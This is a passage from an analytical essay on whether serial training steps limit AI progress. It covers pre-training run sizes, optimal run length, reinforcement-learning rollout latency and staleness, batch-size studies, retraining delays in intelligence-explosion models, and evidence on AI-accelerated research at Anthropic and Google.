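The best evidence comes from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who led the 2018 work on the gradient noise scale. In December he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on LessWrong.

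"Most" allows for some larger runs. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the company's next large run, whose start Anthropic has postponed by at least six weeks. The table shows how many times larger each run would have to be to reach the limits that Epoch AI calculated in 2024.

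| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency limit (2 × 10²⁸) | Latency wall (2 × 10³¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run in 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 400 times | 400,000 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | over 200 times | over 200,000 times |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's assumption) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 67 times | 67,000 times |
| Anthropic's next large run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 13 times | 13,000 times |

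If batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found, efficiency starts to fall only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute of the largest run in the table.

Other companies may have larger runs. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Elon Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters at its Colossus II data center. A model that used all 10 trillion parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is close to the efficiency limit. But a mixture of experts could need far less, so we can't infer much about the size of the run from the parameter count alone.

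In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training compute to keep growing 4.2-fold per year. At that rate, training runs would become inefficient after about three years and reach the latency wall after about seven. If the largest run by the end of 2026 was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same growth rate would still put the efficiency limit about three years away and the latency wall almost eight, no closer than they were in 2024.

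Growth may also be slower from now on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the largest runs grew at this rate, they would reach the efficiency limit in four to five years and the latency wall in about 12.

### Why very long runs are wasteful

A developer could also fit in more steps by training for longer. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date and has a fixed budget for chips. If it starts earlier, the chips have more time to train the model, but it must buy them when they offer less computing power for the money, and it begins with less efficient algorithms.

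Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, while chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar. Together, these make a later start about four times as productive for each year of delay. A run that lasts T years therefore achieves

effective compute ∝ T / (3 × 1.35)^T

where effective compute means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The result is highest at T = 1/ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, the same length that Epoch AI gives as its central estimate. The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing a different length.

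| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A two-year run achieves less than a three-month run on the same budget. Between 6 and 12 months, a run's length hardly matters, so 8.6 months is not a sharp limit.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain (between two- and sixfold per year). Progress may have accelerated since that estimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms now contribute more to capability growth than additional compute. According to 机器之心, the evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early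 2026. If algorithms improved tenfold per year, the best length would be 4.6 months.

The calculation assumes that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips partway through, so its main estimate doesn't count growing budgets as another reason to wait. Developers can also adopt some new methods during a run, such as better data for the later stages. The more they can change during a run, the less they gain by waiting to start it.

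### Are runs reaching this length?

Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Their training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year. At that rate, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The longest runs at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months.

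The available evidence from 2026 neither confirms nor contradicts this. Grok 5, which will be based on one of xAI's two large models, was still unreleased on December 7, eight months after Musk said both were in training. But xAI also spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, so we can't infer from the delay how long the training itself took.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August, and Fable 5.2 by mid-November. These intervals are much shorter than seven months, but the training runs were not necessarily short. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pre-training, not a model trained from scratch. If so, a developer can keep training a model after releasing it, and the newest version may have gone through many more serial steps than would fit between releases. Epoch AI's limit would then apply to the time before a developer starts over with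 a new model, and it would be less strict if each continuation used better data and methods.

The table combines the run lengths with the step times calculated earlier, assuming the time per step stays the same throughout the run.

| Time per step | Steps in 90 days | Steps in 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 s (example run) | 940,000 | 2.7 million |
| About 4 s (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.9 million | 5.7 million |
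| 0.12 s (shortest efficient step, 100 layers) | 62 million | 180 million |
| 4.3 ms (latency minimum, 120 layers) | 1.8 billion | 5.2 billion |

Under the published formulas for batch growth, a run with 100 times the example run's compute would need at most about four times as many steps, or 3.8 million. These would fit into 8.6 months at about 6 seconds per step, which is far above both limits on step time. But the developer would need about 34 times as many chips of the same speed, so chip supply would constrain a run of this size much more than latency would.

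## What has to happen in sequence in reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning run has far fewer training steps, or updates, than a pre-training run, but each step takes longer because the model first has to generate rollouts, which are its own attempts at tasks. A single rollout can take minutes or hours.

### The loop

Many developers use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). One round works as follows:

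1. The model generates several rollouts for each task in the batch. In agent tasks it also runs programs or searches the web and reads the results before continuing.
2. A program or another model gives each rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training system subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
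4. The optimizer changes the parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others less likely.
5. The next round starts with the new parameters.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

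Reinforcement learning involves two nested sequences, the tokens within each rollout and the updates within the run. Extra chips can generate more rollouts at the same time, but they do little to speed up a single rollout, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A developer can make several updates from one round of rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero with 10,400 updates, each based on 512 rollouts. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and divided them among 16 updates, so the run had 650 rounds of generation. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 69 seconds per update and 18 minutes per round.

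R1-Zero answered questions in mathematics, coding and logic, but rollouts take longer when developers train models to work independently on larger tasks. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this should slow progress, because a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task right. If every update has to wait for a two-hour task, a 90-day run can include at most 1,080 updates, compared with 937,500 in the example run. More chips would allow more rollouts per update but would not raise that limit.

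The slowest rollout limits how fast training can proceed. In a coding task that *Heddle* (2026) analyzes, the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains models to build entire software repositories from written specifications. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the average rollout lasted 1.93 hours. But GRPO needs the rewards of all 16 attempts at a task to calculate their advantages, and the longest of the 16 lasted 2.96 hours on average.

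### Updating the model while rollouts continue

If all GPUs wait for the last rollouts to finish, most of them sit idle. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, gives this as the reason for training the model asynchronously. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the model with the rollouts that have finished. The generating GPUs receive new parameters periodically. Some systems, such as the one in *Li²SAO* (2026), can even switch parameters in the middle of a rollout, between two actions of a coding agent.

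According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale implementations are still synchronous, but *PEARL* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use the asynchronous approach.

The price is that the model learns from rollouts that an older version of it produced. Their lag, or staleness, is the number of updates since that version. If rollouts take two hours and an update takes place every 15 minutes, a rollout is eight updates old when it finishes. A limit on the lag therefore also limits the number of updates:

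updates in a run ≤ largest acceptable lag × run time / rollout time

With a lag of up to eight, the 90-day run with two-hour tasks could hold 8,640 updates instead of 1,080.

Developers can control the lag by limiting how many rollouts are in progress at once. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run with a 744-billion-parameter model. The run had up to 128 rollouts in progress and used 64 for each update, so about two updates took place during a typical rollout.

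### How old can a rollout be?

Training systems partly correct for staleness by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. Very large weights would make updates unreliable, so many systems limit them. With a common upper limit of 1.28, this token would no longer contribute to the update if its rollout had a positive advantage. More tokens drop out this way as rollouts get staler.

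Measurements suggest that a moderate lag does little harm. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried several limits on lag and found that a maximum of eight updates worked best. *GAC* (2026) tested larger lags on an 8-billion-parameter model. At a lag of 16, existing correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower on reasoning benchmarks than training without lag, while a new method nearly matched training without lag (53.7% versus 53.8%). At a lag of 32, plain GRPO collapsed, but the new method remained stable.

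A run can tolerate more lag if each update is smaller, but smaller updates remove much of the benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how many updates took place before the generating GPUs received new parameters. For models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to this number. A developer who doubles the number of updates per round therefore has to roughly halve the learning rate, so the model changes no more in each round than before. This applies to plain GRPO at the edge of stability. Below that edge, or with better corrections, extra updates can still help. Short runs may not reveal where the edge is, because unstable runs improved for a while before they collapsed.

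Staleness also affects some tasks more than others. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes lag that builds up while the model generates a rollout from lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits for its update. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting. But harder problems often need longer rollouts, so a system that discards the stalest rollouts would tend to remove the hardest problems from training.

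### The Tencent study of batch size

If the number of updates is limited, a developer can try to learn more from each one by using more rollouts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that when a task takes a million tokens and ends in success or failure, the model receives less than one bit of information per million tokens. Such sparse rewards make the gradient noisy, and averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues measured the noise scale on game-playing agents, including one for Dota, and their results already suggested using very large batches.

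Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the question for language models at the Chinese company Tencent. Training time equals the number of rollouts needed to reach a target divided by the number processed per hour. On the same hardware, a larger batch therefore saves time only if

increase in throughput > increase in rollouts needed

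where both increases are ratios. If a larger batch needs 1.6 times as many rollouts, for example, the system has to process them more than 1.6 times as fast.

To measure both sides, the team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token, on 4,853 mathematics problems. Each update used between 64 and 4,096 problems, or prompts, with eight rollouts per problem. The team scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what each run needed to reach 77% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

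| Prompts per update | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 | 4 min |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 | 6 min |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 | 10 min |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 | 18 min |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 | 34 min |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 | 73 min |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 | 140 min |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 | 10 min |

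With batches of up to 1,024 prompts, the model learned about the same amount from each rollout, so doubling the batch halved the number of updates needed. Starting at 2,048 prompts, it needed 60% more rollouts. The best batch size reached the target 29% sooner than 128 prompts did. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate made training 42% slower.

The time savings came from generation. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, but several rollouts can share one reading, so generating twice as many rollouts takes less than twice as long. Training already processes many tokens at once, so doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts roughly doubled the update time, from 101 to 209 seconds. The Qwen model's generation throughput rose by a factor of up to 1.36. The largest gain, a factor of 2.29, came from a separate experiment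 with one of Tencent's own models, in which collecting four times as many rollouts raised the time from 39 to 68 seconds.

The identical figures of 123,000 rollouts are approximate, because the Tencent team tested the models only at intervals. The comparison also keeps the hardware fixed. The model needed more rollouts with a batch of 4,096 prompts than with 1,024, but it needed only 6 updates rather than 15. A developer with enough extra chips to keep the time per update constant would finish 2.5 times as fast with the larger batch. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts still halved the number of updates, so the study did not reach the point where larger batches stop reducing the number of updates.

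### Does the result hold elsewhere?

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that large batches need more rollouts even below 1,024 prompts. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same square-root rule for the learning rate. With one update per round, batches of 4,096 rollouts needed 20% to 45% more rollouts than batches of 512 to reach the same accuracy. Tencent's results are similar. In its table, these batch sizes correspond to 512 and 64 prompts, and the larger batch needed 20% more rollouts.

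The curvature of the loss explains this. With Adam and the square-root rule, a batch eight times as large moves the model about eight times as far in the useful direction, so the model covers the same distance with an eighth of the updates. But curvature reduces the progress from each longer move, and this effect is greater at higher learning rates. With eight updates per round, raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the critical batch size from about 9,000 rollouts to 2,000. A developer who makes many large updates from each round may therefore be able to use much smaller batches than Tencent's results suggest.

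Reducing the noise in other ways makes small batches more useful. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) considers a critic, a second model that estimates how well a rollout is likely to turn out. The critic makes the gradient less noisy, but wrong estimates can push updates in the wrong direction, and a larger batch doesn't correct this error.

Batch size can also affect how good the model eventually becomes. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with compute (C). They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

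R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting performance, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s the steepness of the rise. Runs with larger batches improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, as did runs that allowed rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Developers therefore have a reason to choose large batches and long rollouts even when these slow early progress.

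The ceiling is hard to predict from short runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both fitted the data very well. Forecasts were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but were less accurate in coding and planning.

### How long published runs take

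Step counts vary widely. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100, about 3.5 times as many as an earlier run known for its length. Runs that train agents tend to be shorter. *QUEST* (2026), which describes agents for online research, reports 320 updates in 80 rounds, and the coding agents in *Li²SAO* trained for 200 steps.

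The next table shows runs with a published or calculable time per update. The last column extends each pace to 90 days.

| Run | Tasks | Updates | Time per update | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Math, coding, logic | 10,400 | 69 s | 113,000 |
| Olmo 3 | Reasoning | – | 17 min | 7,800 |
| Tencent, 1,024 prompts | Math | 15 | 34 min | 3,800 |
| Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | Building software | 48 | 94 min | 1,400 |

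Generation takes up most of this time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, says that training accounted for only 125 of the 1,000 seconds in an average step. Since generation and training overlapped, generation alone determined how long a step took. In an experiment with a coding agent, *PEARL* found that rollouts took 82% of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training.

The Qwen run is the clearest public example of a large model learning from very long tasks. For 61% of the tasks, the longest attempt took at least four hours. Wang and colleagues shortened the run by moving GPUs from generation to training as rollouts finished. The 48 updates took 75 hours, compared with 135 hours when each GPU kept a fixed role and 91 hours when all GPUs switched roles together. During the 75-hour run, the model's score on a test of building software rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

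### Is task length becoming the main constraint?

The critical batch size determines how many updates a run needs, and task length determines how quickly they can follow one another. The table shows the shortest possible time for 1,000 updates with unlimited chips, excluding the time for scoring and for the updates themselves.

| Length of a rollout | Each update waits for new rollouts | Lag of up to 8 updates |
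|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 14 days | 2 days |
| 2 hours | 83 days | 10 days |
| 12 hours | 500 days | 63 days |
| 30 days | 82 years | 10 years |

*KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, reports that a full task can already take more than 12 hours and calls reinforcement learning on complete tasks infeasible for this reason. Developers can reduce the number of updates by enlarging the batch, but only up to a point, and they can't use chips to make a 12-hour task much shorter. If tasks keep getting longer while the number of updates stays the same, task length will eventually become the main factor in how long training takes.

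Some useful training needs far fewer than 1,000 updates. Tencent's model reached its target in 15, and the largest Qwen model improved considerably in 48. But both models had already learned a great deal beforehand, and R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take almost two years at the pace of the Qwen run. A shortage of chips causes part of the waiting. In one of Alibaba's tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, the system assigned up to 1,792 rollouts at once, but the GPUs could run only 1,152 at a time.

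Developers can also avoid waiting for the end of a task. *KLong* starts with short time limits, raises them in stages and splits each rollout into overlapping pieces for training. Wang and colleagues stop rollouts that take too long and score the unfinished work. These methods shorten the wait but give the model less experience of finishing long tasks. A model may also work much faster than a person, so a project that would take a person a month may take the model less time to attempt.

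Progress has not visibly slowed so far. This may be because the workarounds are effective, or because much of the recent progress came from shorter tasks and other phases of training. Sean Goedecke writes in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that Patel has since offered an award for the best answers to four questions about AI, including why progress has not slowed down more.

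Batch size and chip supply still matter more than task length for mathematics and other tasks that take minutes. When agent tasks take hours, task length is already the more important serial constraint, because these tasks keep getting longer and extra chips do little to shorten them. It is not yet a hard limit, since asynchronous training allows thousands of updates on two-hour tasks within 90 days.

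## Do serial steps limit how fast AI improves?

The argument that serial steps limit AI progress rests on four premises:

1. Better models need larger training runs.
2. Larger runs need more steps.
3. A step cannot take less than some minimum time.
4. A run cannot usefully last longer than some maximum time.

If all four hold, training runs have a maximum size that more chips cannot raise. Serial steps could also slow progress long before runs reach that size, because a new model may take months to train no matter how quickly researchers find better methods.

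### Which premises matter today?

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, so models can improve without larger runs. Larger runs need more steps, but only about two to four times as many for 100 times the compute.

The minimum time per step would matter only near the latency wall, which is probably at tens of thousands of times the scale of the largest training runs of 2026.

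Developers already have good reasons to finish a training run within about nine months. For now, this limits how much arithmetic their chips can do, not how many steps they can fit in, so they can still make runs larger by adding chips. But long runs also delay progress. If researchers discover a better training method the day after a 90-day run starts, and the run occupies all their chips, they have to interrupt it or wait for it to finish before they can train a new model with that method. This delay would matter most if AI systems did the research themselves, because each generation would have to finish training before it could help build the next.

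### Six doublings instead of five

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this delay would slow a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and make it faster and faster by improving their own software, while the number of chips stays the same. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, data and the tools built around a model.

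Progress accelerates if better software raises the AI researchers' productivity faster than further improvements become harder to find. Davidson's rough median estimate is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, but the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

This estimate leaves out training time. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers have to find improvements twice as fast and train each new model in half the time. They can shorten training by giving up some of their gains. A method that doubles training efficiency normally lets them train a better model with the same compute, but they can instead train a model as good as the last one with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. Five doublings then go into better models and a sixth into shorter runs, so the pace of progress doubles after six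 doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The extra doubling of software that retraining requires matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of progress without retraining, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) added the extra doubling to a larger simulation, run with many combinations of assumptions. The probability of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the probabilities were 19% and 17%. One reason retraining does not lower these probabilities is that the rule works in both directions, so when software progress slows, developers can let their runs grow longer again, which makes the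 slowdown more gradual. Another is that the simulation's starting speed already accounts for training time.

### Why does the spreadsheet show a longer delay?

Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a much less reassuring answer. It begins when developers have spent 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP training an AI system that can do all AI research. Half of the chips then go to finding better algorithms and the other half to further training the system. In the comparison without retraining, all the chips go to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how long each version takes before its equations give infinitely good software, though in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

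| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasted 30 days | First run lasted 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first run takes 100 days, retraining makes the process about three times as long. Davidson concludes that the process is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are shorter by then or developers make large gains without retraining. The bottom row is the only one well below ten months, and it also assumes that research starts more than twice as fast as in the other rows.

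Davidson attributes the difference between the two versions to their assumptions about run length. The five-or-six calculation assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over research completely. The spreadsheet assumes that software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but that the latest run still took 100 days. New training then takes a long time to outweigh the old. The system's effective training compute grows by only 60% in the first 60 days and reaches 2.5 times its original value after 100 days. By day 200, when algorithms are much better, it has grown 13-fold. The spreadsheet is therefore a better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the calculation is better if the change is gradual.

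Splitting the chips between research and training also adds to the delay. In the spreadsheet, research advances in proportion to the compute it gets, so giving half the chips to training would double the time even if new models were ready immediately. This doubling is about as large as the entire delay when the first training run takes 30 days. The threefold delay therefore comes from a shortage of chips as well as the time training takes.

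### How far can developers shorten a run?

Forethought states that the estimate of six doublings depends on developers being able to parallelize training sufficiently. If they cannot, retraining could slow progress much more.

If a developer halves a run's compute, keeps the same chips and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the model and the data each shrink by 29%. The number of steps grows with the data as D^0.53, so it falls by only 17%. To finish the run in half the time, each step must take about 60% as long as before (0.5/0.83). At first this happens automatically. With the smaller model and a 15% smaller batch, each step needs 40% less arithmetic, so it takes 40% less time if the chips work as efficiently as before.

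The developer can repeat this until the chips have too little work per step to stay efficient. Beyond that point, each halving of compute cuts the time by less than half, until steps reach the latency minimum and can't get any shorter. The table applies this to the example run and to the run in Forethought's spreadsheet. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 29 trillion parameters on about 580 trillion tokens. If the number of steps grows at the usual rate from the example run's 940,000, this larger run takes 6.5 million steps of 1.3 seconds each.

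| Starting point | Time per step | Halvings before chips become inefficient | Halvings before the latency minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run, 90 days, 120 layers | 8.3 s | 8 (run takes 8 hours) | about 15 (4 minutes) |
| Run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 100 days, 380 layers | 1.3 s | 2 (25 days) | 9 (5 hours) |

The last column assumes full efficiency throughout, so real runs would take longer. The table also uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for 2024 hardware and keeps the number of layers fixed as the model shrinks. Newer hardware or shallower models would allow more halvings.

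Forethought's assumption is safe for today's runs, but for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP it would begin to fail once the run's length had been halved twice. If developers use only one in six doublings of software efficiency to shorten their runs, two halvings would take 12 doublings, which would make software about 4,000 times as efficient. Nine halvings would take 54 doublings, a factor of about 10¹⁶. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by a total factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before it reaches fundamental limits, so it might stop improving before training steps reach their minimum length.

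If steps did reach their minimum duration, training time would fall only as fast as the number of steps. To halve it, developers would have to cut compute to about a fourteenth, which would take almost four doublings of efficiency instead of one. The pace of progress would then double after about nine doublings of efficiency rather than six. Acceleration would take about 75% longer than without retraining, which would still delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

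Two other obstacles could appear sooner. Davidson and Houlden's range describes how much better a model could become with the same compute. They think the compute needed for an equally good model can fall much less, because below some amount the model can't be trained at all. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is also hard to speed up. Even with unlimited chips and rollouts up to eight updates old, a thousand updates on two-hour tasks take about ten days.

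### Progress without a new long run

Developers can also improve their systems without training a new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several ways to do this and argues that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

One option is to keep training an existing model. Forethought's spreadsheet describes this case, because its system builds on its earlier training instead of starting over. Claude Fable 5.2 may be a real example, if Nesov is right that Anthropic made it by training Fable 5 further. Further training still takes serial steps, but fewer are needed before the next release. However, a new architecture often cannot use an old model's parameters, so some improvements still require training from scratch.

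Developers can also get better results from a finished model by writing better instructions, fine-tuning it briefly or improving its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. According to an analysis that Forethought cites, a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. Making a model run faster also helps, because a model doing AI research can then get more done before the next model is ready.

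Parallel experiments help developers make better use of each long run. Researchers can test ideas on small models and predict how those ideas will work on large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

An experiment with a thousandth of the example run's compute would take about 150,000 steps, or nine days on 1% of the chips. A developer could run 100 such experiments at once and finish ten rounds in 90 days, with each round building on the results of the last. If each experiment used 10% of the chips, it would take only 22 hours, but only ten could run at once, so the developer would finish about 100 rounds in the same 90 days. The total is about 1,000 experiments either way, but using more chips for each one allows more rounds with fewer ideas tested per round.

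### Do experiments become the bottleneck?

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team with AI assistance can write and debug its code in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a cluster to find out whether an idea works. As researchers speed up, a larger share of the total time goes to waiting for chips and checking results.

Data from Anthropic fit this argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the capabilities of the company's models have advanced about twice as fast as before.

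In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a 12-fold speed-up from the company's internal models.

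Davidson and Houlden get a similar result from a different formula. They assume that ten times as much research labor only doubles the pace of software progress, partly because labor is only one of the inputs and partly because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times as much labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, but ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that if Anthropic did so, AI assistance accounts for less than half of its acceleration. METR had estimated 80%.

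These formulas include the total compute for experiments but not how long each experiment takes. They imply that more chips or more labor can always speed up research, which would be false if experiments had reached a minimum duration. Experiments today are probably far from that minimum. In the earlier example, a developer with ten times as many chips could run each small experiment in 22 hours instead of nine days and still run 100 at a time. The main constraint on experiments is therefore the number of chips, not the number of serial steps. Serial steps could become the main constraint if researchers had so many chips that adding more no longer made their experiments faster.

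### How often do new models appear?

If serial training were already holding back progress, we might expect long gaps between releases. In 2025, Forethought estimated the gap between new frontier models at one to two years, although a training run took only about three months. Recent gaps are much shorter. The first row of the table uses Epoch AI's list of models that set a record on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests.

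| Releases | Time between releases |
|---|---|
| Record-setting models from OpenAI and Google, September 2024 to April 2025 | 96, 104 and 16 days |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, June to November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Four Gemini 4 models, October 13 to November 18, 2026 | 12 days on average |

These gaps between releases do not show how long training takes. Different companies train models at the same time, and a single company can overlap its own runs. If a company starts a 90-day run every month, it can release a model every month, even though each takes 90 days to train. Several releases can also come from one long run.

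According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed in July that pre-training for Gemini 4 had begun. Google released the first model, Argon, on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), at least ten weeks after pre-training started. It released three more models in the next five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes the four models as different compromises between speed and depth, so they may have a common origin.

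Measures of capability are more informative than release dates. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from training phases that have few steps. But Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer.

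### Two companies, two results

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far that AI assistance can speed up progress despite long training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

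The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether METR considered the length of training runs.

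Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated parts of the process, but people were still involved.

In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, was a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remarks along with figures from the October report. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

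The two statements are compatible because the October report measured the speed of the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu named a cause of recent gains without saying how large its effect was. Three of the four Gemini 4 releases came after the report. AI assistance may have begun to matter more in those weeks, or it may have helped Google turn one large pre-training run into several products without speeding up the run itself.

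Neither statement identifies serial training as the reason progress had not accelerated by October. A more likely reason is that most code changes still depended on human guidance. A limited supply of chips for experiments may also have contributed.

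## How much can a model change between two checkpoints?

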